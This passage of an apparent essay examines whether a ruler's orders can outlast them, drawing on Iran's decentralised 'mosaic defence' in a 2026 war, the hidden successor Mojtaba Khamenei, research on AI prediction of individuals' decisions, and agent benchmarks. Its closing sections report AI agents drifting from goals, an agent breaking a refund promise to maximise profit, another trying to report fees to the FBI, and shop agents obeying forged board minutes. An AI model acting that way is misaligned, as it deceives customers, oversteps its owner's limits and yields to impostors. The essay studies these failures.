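Iranian planners began preparing for such an attack in the mid-2000s, after watching the United States invade neighbouring Iraq. The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* describes how Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the IRGC from 2007 to 2019, split its command into 31 cells that could each fight on if an enemy destroyed the others. Iranians call the arrangement *mosaic defence* because each province has its own cell. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist quoted in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, said that provincial commanders can make their own decisions when cut off from Tehran. The plan also named successors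 for commanders, so a unit that lost its commander did not have to wait for Tehran to appoint another.

On 1 March, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance. He did not say who had issued the instructions or what they contained. Khamenei had final authority over military matters, so he had presumably approved them. If Araghchi was right, Iranian forces spent the first days of the war following a dead ruler's standing orders.

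The plan was designed mainly to defeat a land invasion. In its full version, as Carvalho and Rego explain in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026), the IRGC and its volunteer militia, the Basij, would ambush invading troops in cities and attack their supply lines. In March 2026 the attack came from the air, and Iran answered mostly with missiles and drones. Provincial commanders therefore had to apply the plan to a situation it only partly covered.

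### What the missile fire can show

In the first week Iran fired at Israel, at American bases and diplomatic buildings, and at energy facilities in the Persian Gulf. Sascha Bruchmann, a military analyst who spoke to RFE/RL, concluded from this that Iran's command-and-control system was still functioning. Heavy fire would be expected if surviving generals were sending new orders, but also if isolated units were following the advance instructions, so it does not prove that those instructions worked.

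Coordinated fire is a better clue than continued fire to how isolated the units were, because thirty-one isolated commands could all keep shooting but would find it hard to shoot together. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center expected dispersed units to have less impact for that reason. Carvalho and Rego nevertheless say Iran coordinated its fire on several fronts. If they are right, either the units were less isolated than Araghchi claimed or their instructions included something like a timetable.

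Mosaic defence already existed during the war of June 2025, but it helped Iran much less than it did in 2026. Israel set out to kill Iran's senior commanders within 48 hours. Iran replied with twelve waves of missiles and drones over eleven days, but the attacks became less coordinated and less effective as the war went on. Carvalho and Rego think the loss of commanders was partly responsible, along with the destruction of launchers and radars. They suggest that mosaic defence worked better in 2026 because Iran was not surprised this time. A large American build-up had given it time to coordinate responses and plan for several contingencies.

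This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two wars, which differed in many other ways. If it is correct, having a written doctrine for twenty years was not enough, and living commanders also had to prepare their subordinates shortly before the attack.

Khamenei's office was also vacant for only eight days, until a new leader took over on 8 March. Iran's constitution gives a dead leader's duties to a temporary council made up of the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior cleric, so the country had living people in charge during that time. A unit that had lost contact with Tehran might still have had no effective superior for some of those days.

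### Attacks that Iran disowned

One of the early attacks hit a port in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Araghchi said the attack had not been Iran's choice and explained that the units were isolated and acting on general instructions. On 4 March, Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile near its border. The next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport. According to RFE/RL, the head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks in unusually direct terms. Missiles and drones also hit hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf states, and analysts thought poor coordination or navigation errors might be the cause.

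It is hard to say which of these attacks were mistakes in applying the instructions. A drone can miss, and a commander can misread an order or follow it correctly and produce a result that the leadership regrets. The US Navy has had access to ports in Oman for years, so an order to attack facilities used by American forces could cover one of them, whether or not its author had Oman in mind. Khamenei was no longer alive to clarify what he meant, and outsiders can't settle the question without seeing the instructions.

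Araghchi's account is the best public evidence that the units were acting on advance instructions, but he had reasons to exaggerate their independence. A foreign minister who wants good relations with Oman has good reason to blame an attack on units that nobody in Tehran controls. He also presented this decentralisation as a strength, writing that it "enables us to decide when – and how – war will end".

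Iran's allies abroad had even less guidance. A source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, told The National that the groups had no regional command room and relied on a "shared understanding" of the risks. Within days Hezbollah was fighting a full-scale war with Israel, some Iraqi militias had claimed a few attacks, and the Houthis in Yemen were staying out. The Houthis may have sincerely believed that the shared understanding allowed them to stay out, but doing so also kept them from being bombed.

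### Whether the units would stop

The two sides declared a ceasefire on 8 April, but it is unclear how quickly every unit stopped firing. The firing had at least died down by late August, since the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, August 28, 2026* reports nothing significant under its heading on Iran's strike campaign. If provincial commanders had kept firing for weeks after the ceasefire against Tehran's wishes, that would have been striking evidence that living leaders can lose control of orders given in advance.

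The units may have held their fire because they obeyed the new leadership or because they were short of weapons, and a lull is consistent with either. Bruchmann had expected the attacks to last as long as Iran had missiles and launchers, and he doubted that it could replace them after strikes on its factories.

Mosaic defence allows commanders to act without orders from Tehran, but it doesn't require them to ignore such orders once communications are restored. Like the nuclear arrangements, it was not designed for resisting living superiors.

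Of the four requirements, the Iranian case is most informative about applying orders to new cases. Officers used general instructions to choose targets in a war different from the one their planners mainly had in mind, and some of the results embarrassed their own government. Preserving the instructions was easy, since officers had to remember them for only days or weeks. Maintenance was harder, because each missile fired reduced the stockpile and the air strikes were destroying the means to make more. There is very little evidence on refusing contrary orders from living people.

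People also carried out every instruction. They could recognise that a target was in a neutral country, worry about being court-martialled, or decide that the war was lost. New commanders replaced the dead, so an officer following February's orders usually had, or would soon have, a new superior.

### A successor nobody sees

The Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, elected Mojtaba Khamenei on 8 March. He was 56 and, according to *Mojtaba Khamenei Follows In Father's Footsteps As Iran's New Supreme Leader*, had never addressed an audience outside a seminary classroom. Few Iranians know how he speaks or writes, so they would find it hard to notice if somebody else were writing his messages. GDN Online relayed a Reuters report that the IRGC had forced his selection through because it saw him as a more pliant version of his father. If the report is right,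 the IRGC, which is best placed to speak in his name, also put him in office.

Accounts of his injuries conflict. After his election, a state television announcer called him a *janbaz*, a word for someone seriously wounded in war, but Ynet's *Iran’s new supreme leader badly wounded, still governing from seclusion, report says* notes that the government had issued no formal statement on his injuries. An early Reuters report described him as only lightly wounded. In April, the Reuters journalists Parisa Hafezi and Angus McDowall cited three people close to his circle who said the strike had disfigured his face and badly injured one or both of his legs. At the end of that month, a senior cleric insisted that he was in "full physical health" (bne IntelliNews, *Iran says Supreme Leader Khamenei in 'good health' leadership insists*, 2026).

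Severe injuries would not by themselves amount to incapacity. Hafezi and McDowall's sources described the new supreme leader as mentally sharp, and two of them said he was joining meetings with senior officials by audio link. Reuters could not verify this, according to Politis' *Iran's New Supreme Leader Recovering From Severe Injuries, Sources Say*. But Hempel, Morrison and colleagues (2026) thought circumstantial evidence suggested that he was "still badly injured or otherwise incapacitated" (*이란 업데이트 특별 보고서, 2026년 3월 20일*, a Korean repost of an English-language report). According to All Israel News, the London *Times* reported that he was in a severe condition and being treated in Qom.

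His absence from public view is weak evidence either way, because a healthy man in his position would also hide. Iranian officials reportedly feared that the United States and Israel would try to kill him if they learned where he was. That fear explains the lack of public appearances better than it explains the lack of any recording of his voice.

In July the new supreme leader was absent from the main funeral ceremonies for his father. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) notes that he did not even send a written message. Some Iranians might take this to mean that he was too ill to send one. But the silence is also slight evidence against the theory that aides were inventing his statements, since they could easily have written a funeral message and would have had good reason to.

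### Meetings with the leader

President Masoud Pezeshkian announced on 7 May that he had talked with Mojtaba Khamenei in person for two and a half hours. Euronews' *Iran's president says he met Ayatollah Mojtaba Khamenei amid persistent health rumours* (2026) calls this the first public confirmation that a senior official had seen the Supreme Leader since his appointment. Iranian state television then reported that General Ali Abdollahi, who heads the joint operational command, had also met the Supreme Leader. Kurdistan 24's *Iranian Military Commander Meets Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei* adds that the Supreme Leader had reportedly issued new military directives.

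Pezeshkian's later remarks are hard to reconcile. On 21 July he said contact with the leader was "increasing day by day", but in early August he called communication "very difficult", The Jerusalem Post reported. On 10 August he said a man who could sit and talk for seven or eight hours couldn't have health problems (The New Region, *Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei ‘completely healthy’*, 2026). Yet unnamed sources cited by The Quint described a brief meeting at a secret location, where the president was not allowed to see the leader's face or shake his hand. If that is true, Pezeshkian may have been less sure whom he was talking to than his remarks suggested.

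Iran's enemies also think its leader is alive and taking part. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) summarised a CNN report from May that American intelligence agencies believed he was helping to shape war strategy and negotiations, and was communicating through couriers and in person. The agencies were uncertain how much authority he had. President Trump said in June that he was "involved, absolutely". *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cites Israeli officials who said he had survived but was badly wounded. These governments could have embarrassed Iran by declaring its leader incapable, so their assessments carry some weight. However, Washington was also negotiating with Tehran and may have preferred to believe that somebody there could approve a deal.

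On balance, the evidence suggests that he is badly wounded but takes some part in government. It doesn't establish how large a part, and it is too contradictory to justify calling him incapacitated.

### Who is making the decisions

Most analysts describe a group in power. *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, a June AFP report on Space War, quotes the political scientist Thomas Juneau, who thought power lay with an "informal committee" of IRGC commanders and a few senior politicians. Another expert in the report, Farzan Sabet, thought Mojtaba Khamenei probably oversaw the general direction of policy with help from his office. In August The National (2026) cited an American institute that named three men as running daily affairs: Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament; Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr, the head of the Supreme National Security Council; and Ahmad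 Vahidi, the new commander of the IRGC.

Important decisions still go out under Mojtaba Khamenei's name. Orders in his name appointed a group of top military commanders in early August and made Hossein Taeb commander of the Basij on 17 August. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes the commanders appointed in early August as at least as uncompromising as the men they replaced. Whoever issues these appointments has real power, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the leader himself, an aide, or the commanders themselves.

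An episode on 28 August tested how much authority the leader's name carried. A message on his official Telegram account warned officials against "disappointing speech", which seemed to refer to recent public complaints about the economy. Shortly afterwards, television broadcast an address in which Pezeshkian described at length how bad the economy was. The Institute for the Study of War does not know whether he recorded the address before the warning appeared, or whether Mojtaba Khamenei or somebody close to him runs the account.

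If Pezeshkian knew about the warning, he may have doubted that it came from the leader or judged that he could safely ignore it. An AI system that accepted the account as proof of identity would have obeyed whoever had the password and immediately started taking down officials' gloomy speeches.

Ali Khamenei's policies have mostly stayed in place so far. Written statements in the name of his son Mojtaba repeat his hostility to America and Israel, and the August message recommended the "resistance economy", a long-standing hard-line answer to sanctions. But officials openly argue for changing course. One of Pezeshkian's vice-presidents said in August that Iran should stop enriching uranium if that would prevent American strikes on its industry, and Pezeshkian himself said it would be better to end the war. They have not prevailed. The regime has survived Ali Khamenei's death, and his policies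 appear to continue mainly because powerful hardliners still want them and oppose concessions.

In September, i24NEWS's *Iran's unseen Supreme Leader fuels doubts as hard-liners expand influence* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that Mojtaba Khamenei's long absence still had people asking who was directing the country. On 2 December, Oghbai (2026) wrote in *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials* that the clerical establishment was still trying to establish his standing as a religious scholar. Oghbai was writing for an exiled opposition group that wants the regime to fall, and may have interpreted ordinary publicity uncharitably.

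The war has not ended. At the start of December, Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials promised to break the American blockade of their ports, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). Officials in Tehran will have to decide how to break it, and instructions from February are unlikely to help them much.

### Videos and AI-made images

Giant billboards in Tehran show Mojtaba Khamenei beside his father and Ruhollah Khomeini, the republic's founder. On 8 August the Iranian news agency Mehr released a video in which Mojtaba appeared to be talking to several people. Xinhua's *Iranian news agency releases rare video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba* (2026) notes that Mehr did not say when or where it was filmed, or who the other people were. The clip lasted less than 15 seconds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba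 Khamenei*. Iranian media released more footage on 24 August, but it was archive footage from before he became leader, according to a caption in Hafezi and McDowall's *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (2026).

AI-made images of him have also circulated. They are not evidence of his health, and they make real pictures less persuasive, because any new photograph of him might also be AI-made. Officials could once have shown that he was alive by filming him with that morning's newspaper, but AI can now produce a convincing version of that scene and could presumably show his face without its injuries.

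A long conversation with someone who knew him well before the war would be harder to fake, if the visitor could see him and had no stake in whether he was fit to lead. Pezeshkian and Abdollahi both have a stake, because they serve in the government whose authority depends on his fitness.

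## Whether AI can predict or imitate an absent person's decisions

Iranian officers who had lost contact with Tehran had to guess whether a dead leader's instructions covered a port in Oman. An AI system would constantly have to make such guesses if it tried to do what a dead ruler would now want. Relatives of unconscious patients guess what the patient would want every day, and researchers have measured how often they are right.

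### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

When a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions, most American states tell doctors to turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, whose job is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies of surrogates. The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one, patients imagine being in a coma and unlikely to wake, and say whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, while their surrogates separately predict their answers. Across the studies, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

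Surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' treatment wishes no more accurately than those assigned by law. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, although the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent and includes a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to patients discuss their own values with a researcher.

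Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule based on what most Americans want, which used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance that they would end up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, surrogates' knowledge of the patient gave them no measurable advantage over the rule, which was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for the surrogates.

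High accuracy can also mean very little when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and 96 per cent were right. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5 per cent of surrogates predicted that they would. Even if the surrogates had been paired with strangers, they would have agreed about 95.1 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). A statistic called kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance,

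κ = (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*) = (0.960 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios kappa was slightly below zero.

The same problem would arise in judging the invented president's police system. Suppose the president would have wanted an arrest over 20 of every 1,000 posts about the government. A system that never arrested anyone would be right about 98 per cent of the posts but would make none of the arrests the president wanted.

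### AI predictors for patients

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed giving the surrogate's task to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained further on data about one patient. Earlier proposals had relied on statistics about similar people. A common objection to those, set out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, is that treatment should reflect a patient's own values and not correlations with age, race or income. The objection is even stronger for a ruler, because what most rulers would do does not establish what this one ordered.

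Nobody had finished and formally tested the personalised version by April 2026, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. The nearest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used other machine-learning methods on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its three models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They were right up to 70.6 per cent of the time, and all of them did better than the participants' partners. Two of the models' developers had earlier criticised Earp's proposal as too optimistic.

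All these figures compare predictions with what people say about an imagined illness, which may differ from what they would want once ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes stayed stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. A predictor that perfectly matched patients' earlier answers would therefore still get some of their current wishes wrong.

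### Simulating a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a language model imitated people with how consistent those people were themselves. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played games for real money, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. For each person, the researchers gave a language model the interview or other background and asked it to answer as that person would.

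The first version of the study, from 2024, reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when asked again. The revised version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives its results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| How the answer was predicted | Correct answers |
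|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation given only age, race and similar details | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation was about 92 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves, while giving everyone the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the same measure. The simulation therefore covered about two-thirds of the distance from that guess to people's own consistency, which is a more informative figure than the 92 per cent. This substantial gain came from information about the individual.

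The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did in games with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation's predictions differed from people's choices by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The model predicted that people would maximise their earnings more than they did. A ruler's orders have consequences for the ruler, so they may be more like choices in these games than like survey answers.

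### Weaker results on new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins", AI models of 1,784 real people, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins' responses with the people's in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as 100 per cent minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 74.8 per cent, versus 74.6 per cent for models given only a person's demographic details and 62.9 per cent for random answers. The average correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, roughly the correlation between height and intelligence.

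*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed AI predictions from four datasets, including Peng's, and found that in every one, predicting the average human answer to each question for everyone was more accurate than the AI. The AI's accuracy came mostly from predicting which questions get high answers and which get low ones.

People's inconsistency explains only part of this failure. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61 per cent of the variation around the average answer was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes coriander. The AI recovered about a tenth of that part, whereas a person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent. Using other models, describing the person more fully and training further on human answers still left most of that part unrecovered.

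The AI recovered about a quarter of what was specific to the person and the question on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1 per cent on 29 questions about other topics. A ruler's views on policy may therefore be among the easier things to predict.

Park and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging. Their best simulation agreed with the person it represented 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation only 64 per cent, so it had learned something specific to that person. The newer model may account for some of the difference from Peng's twins. The test also favoured the simulation, because some survey attitudes are a good guide to others, although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng's participants faced new tasks. The police system in June also faces a new task, because the president never ruled on jokes about the state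 funeral.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a November study of personality questionnaires, also warns that a low average error does not prove that a model has captured the individual. It found convincing results only for a few combinations of model and personality trait.

### Politicians and judges

Experiments on officials are closer to the case of a ruler. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) asked language models, now several generations old, to vote as each of 710 members, and compared the results with 27,770 real votes. The best model scored 0.793 on weighted F1, which penalises both false predictions of a given vote and failures to predict real ones. Predicting a vote in favour every time scored 0.666. The models did worst on members of the far left and far right and almost never predicted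 an abstention. A member's national party was the most useful clue, but it would probably help less with an autocrat, who usually sets the party line.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, tested ten recent models on 110 divided cases from the US Supreme Court. AI first read a justice's earlier opinions and wrote a profile of their legal philosophy, such as how they weighed moral principle against the written law. The models then used the profile, without the justice's name, to predict how that justice answered the main question in a case. Since every case supplied one justice from each side, a model with no profile would be right exactly half the time. With profiles, the models were right 61.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was right 71.2 per cent of the time.

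Within these averages, the models were right about 83 per cent of the justices who wrote for the majority but only 41 per cent of the dissenters. Without a profile, they picked the majority's answer 91 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because they had read about the outcomes in training. The profiles made them much more accurate about dissenters, but often not enough to overcome the preference for the majority's answer. A dead ruler's system would have the same trouble with matters on which the ruler had disagreed with most people, and successors are most likely to want to cancel the orders that concern those matters.

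Intelligence agencies try to predict actual rulers. The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times, describes a CIA tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The article includes no figures on how often the virtual leaders are right.

### Why a ruler is harder to predict

Rulers face decisions they have never made before and few other people ever make. A president's handling of ten ordinary protests may be a poor guide to how they would handle a mutiny in the capital's garrison, and there may be no earlier mutiny to learn from. This may make rulers harder to predict than survey participants, whose views on religion are some guide to their views on marriage.

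The record is also misleading in ways an interview with an ordinary citizen usually isn't, because speechwriters draft a ruler's speeches, censors edit them, and the ruler has reasons to lie. Suppose the president always said in public that the law against insults protected the nation's dignity, but told the interior minister to use it only against people with a large following. A model trained on the speeches would arrest the fifteen-year-old, while one trained on the private instructions would probably leave her alone.

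Rulers change their minds. While a ruler is alive, each new decision shows whether the system's last prediction was right. After the ruler dies, nobody can check new predictions this way, even as the cases become less like those the system was tested on. Earp and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with patients, because nobody can ask a patient who has died whether the decision was right. They recommend comparing methods on people who can still answer, which would also be the best available test for a ruler's system.

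A ruler may leave far more evidence than a two-hour interview, such as decades of speeches, decrees, letters and cabinet minutes. But more text of the same kind may add little. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, the accuracy of the interview simulations fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Ahn's results suggest that earlier answers to the same question help much more. The president's own decisions in five thousand insult cases would therefore be a better guide than fifty years of speeches.

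A ruler could also train the system while alive. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people train an AI agent to represent them in decisions about their future medical care, and reported 86.7 per cent agreement with it. The group was very small, and its members were present to correct the agent. For a stricter trial, the president could have the system record its prediction before each real decision, then compare the two. Some of Earp's commentators suggest letting AI draft a patient's advance instructions for the patient to edit and approve. The president could similarly approve rulings on several hundred imaginary posts.

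This would make the kind of AI interpreter Finnveden and colleagues propose considerably more credible for a repetitive order like the one about insults. It would help less with events nobody thought to rehearse. A busy president might also approve the drafts without reading them, and the system would then learn from its own judgments instead of the president's.

A system could keep arresting people for years even if it misjudged a third of the doubtful cases, jailing some for jokes the president would not have punished. But the more it had to guess, the less its decisions would be the president's, and the weaker the case for calling the result order survival.

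### Sounding like someone

Imitating how a person talks is easier than predicting what they would decide. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) reports that a language model given posts by individual members of Congress could write new ones largely indistinguishable from the members' actual posts. A convincing post about a bill doesn't show that the model can predict the member's vote.

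People who know someone well are harder to fool than strangers. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues chatted by text with the author and the system without knowing which was which, and 13 identified the author. In ten other rounds, the system and a friend both pretended to be the author, and the judges chose the system seven times. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from chance. The rules also banned personal questions, such as what someone had given a friend for their birthday, which are the obvious way to catch an impostor. Wellyanto and colleagues mention another experiment in which imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers, who make up most of the people who obey a ruler.

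### Khan, Suharto and Bongo

Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in prison for four months when his party played a speech in an AI copy of his voice at an online rally in December 2023. He had sent notes through his lawyers, and the party turned them into a speech in his style. It released another AI speech claiming victory after the election in February 2024. Khan had approved the message in outline, though others chose many of the words, and he was alive to disown it if they got it wrong. Shortly before the vote, a fake recording had also circulated in which he seemed to call for a boycott. His lawyers had carried the approved message out of the prison, but a listener could not reliably tell approved words from invented ones by the sound.

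Even if an AI system accurately predicts what a dead ruler would say, the ruler has not said it. In January 2024, a senior politician in the Indonesian party Golkar posted an AI-made video of Suharto urging people to vote for the party's candidates. Suharto, who had ruled Indonesia for three decades with Golkar's support, had been dead for almost 16 years. He might well have said the same if he had been alive, but he had never approved the words, and the party was using his face to deliver its own message.

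In Gabon, a probably genuine video of the president caused trouble because people thought it might be fake. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia and later went to Morocco to recover. His government said little about his condition. In his New Year's address his face looked stiff and he hardly blinked, and some opponents called the video a *deepfake*, an AI-made imitation of a real person. A week later soldiers seized the state radio station, saying the address had increased their doubts about his ability to govern. The coup failed within hours. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and a stroke could explain his appearance. Bongo stayed in office until another coup in 2023. AI-made images of Mojtaba Khamenei have since raised similar doubts in Iran.

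### Who controls a system that obeys a voice

If the president had told the police system to obey spoken orders instead of asking for a fingerprint and passphrase, anyone who could imitate the president's voice could add names to the arrest list. The interior minister could imitate it to free the detainees. A voice is a poor password because it isn't secret, and rulers give forgers more material with every speech they broadcast, which they do more than almost anyone. The large record that might help a system predict the president's decisions would also help someone impersonate the president.

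The essay *Will politicians and terrorist leaders live forever in the age of AI?* predicts that fear of hackers manipulating AI versions of dead leaders could destroy all trust in these systems. A human general who receives a strange order can call the president's office or ask what the other generals are doing. A machine could make similar checks, but if it needed an official to confirm each order, that official could block the president.

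A *digital signature* is much harder to forge than a voice. The president signs each order with a secret number called a key, and the system can check that the signer had the key and that nobody has altered the order since. But the signature doesn't show that the signer is the president, or that the president is alive, conscious and free to refuse. If the key is lost when the president dies, nobody can change the orders, but an aide who finds it can govern in the president's name. The president could instead divide the key among five officials so that any three could sign together, but those three could then take control.

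The system might also use its model of the president to reject orders that seem out of character. This would stop clumsy forgeries, but it would also block some genuine orders that reflect a change of mind. It would do little against a careful forger, who could make a small change, such as adding one name to a list of four thousand.

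## How AI agents behave when left with old instructions

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which the person an AI agent works for dies, disappears or loses office partway through the task. The closest works are two speculative designs, which explore a possible future by building pieces of it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) lets visitors to a website write a will for an AI agent and watch the agent rehearse it in a simulation, where it meets a grieving relative, an impostor and a request the will doesn't cover. The site never activates the wills. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) presents an imaginary trading agent whose owner has died. The agent runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by thousands of computers, and the family has a death certificate and a court order but no address to send them to.

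Hu and Fangting expect such an agent to behave as usual at first and then drift, because nobody is left to notice its mistakes and the market rewards whatever keeps it solvent. This prediction is plausible but untested, but researchers have measured how well agents keep to a goal and how they handle months of simulated work.

### Keeping to a goal

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of simulated investments. Each agent got a goal in its first instructions, then either faced pressure to pursue a different one or spent some time on a second goal as a step towards the first. A drift score measured how far the agent's choices departed from a neutral baseline.

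Every agent drifted from its goal to some degree, and drifted more over long tasks and under deliberate pressure. The best one, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in the hardest setting. The drift seems to happen partly because agents increasingly copy patterns from earlier in the record as it grows longer. This habit could lead the invented president's police system away from his orders or keep it following them. If the system copies its own past arrests, it might go on making them after the president's death, and an observer could easily mistake the repetition for loyalty.

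*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used the same trading simulation to test newer models. They mostly resisted direct pressure, but many drifted when they took over the records of a weaker agent that had already drifted. How well a model ranked instructions by authority was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift. Inherited drift matters for any order that has to outlast the model enforcing it. If the old police model had begun arresting people for complaining about potholes, its replacement might read the case files and treat those arrests as precedents. The resets and fresh judges that Finnveden and colleagues propose would help only if the fresh copy didn't rely on the same files.

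In both studies the original instruction stayed in force, so an agent that ignored it was making a mistake. But an agent might be right to drop a dead ruler's order.

### Months of simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. Over roughly two thousand messages, each agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But in its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476.

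The failures usually started with a small misreading, such as concluding that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. The agent then got stuck repeating itself or abandoned the job. In one run it decided to close the business, which the simulation didn't allow, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account it tried to report the charges to the FBI. These breakdowns generally came well after the agent's memory had filled up, so running out of memory was not the direct cause. An owner reading the emails could have cleared up the confusion with one reply.

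Newer models are much better at this. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Andon Labs, which made both versions, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, and it did things most owners would have forbidden, such as promising a customer a refund and then not paying it. People often write "whatever it takes" only for emphasis, but a dead or incapacitated ruler can't explain that to an agent that takes the phrase literally.

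More recent benchmarks give agents larger businesses to run. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan et al., 2026) tests agents on online shops whose suppliers follow fixed rules, so that other researchers can reproduce a run. *AutoVend* (2026) covers vending machines at several sites and tracks how performance changes over time, partly because a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded. The balance also shows little about obedience, since an agent could make a large profit while ignoring half of the owner's instructions.

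Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with people from Andon Labs stocking the fridge. The model sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. A second phase with newer models went better.

The closest thing to a test with a rival claimant took place in late 2025, in a version of the shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. A reporter gave the agent running the shop forged board minutes saying that the board had suspended the authority of the AI "chief executive" supervising it. Both agents accepted the document, and the shop began giving its stock away. This was one incident, though, with models that are now a year old. Their developers had trained them to be helpful to the people around them, whereas a ruler would train agents to be suspicious.

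### Whole jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and small video games. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether its work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent in November 2026, and the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 on about 21 per cent.

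At that rate of improvement, an AI system may soon be able to do most of the office work in a police service. But each project in the index starts with a client's brief and ends with a judge who can compare the result with a professional's. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client, belonging to a team or waiting weeks to see whether something worked. A system following a dead president's orders would have no client to talk to, and much of its work would take weeks to show results.

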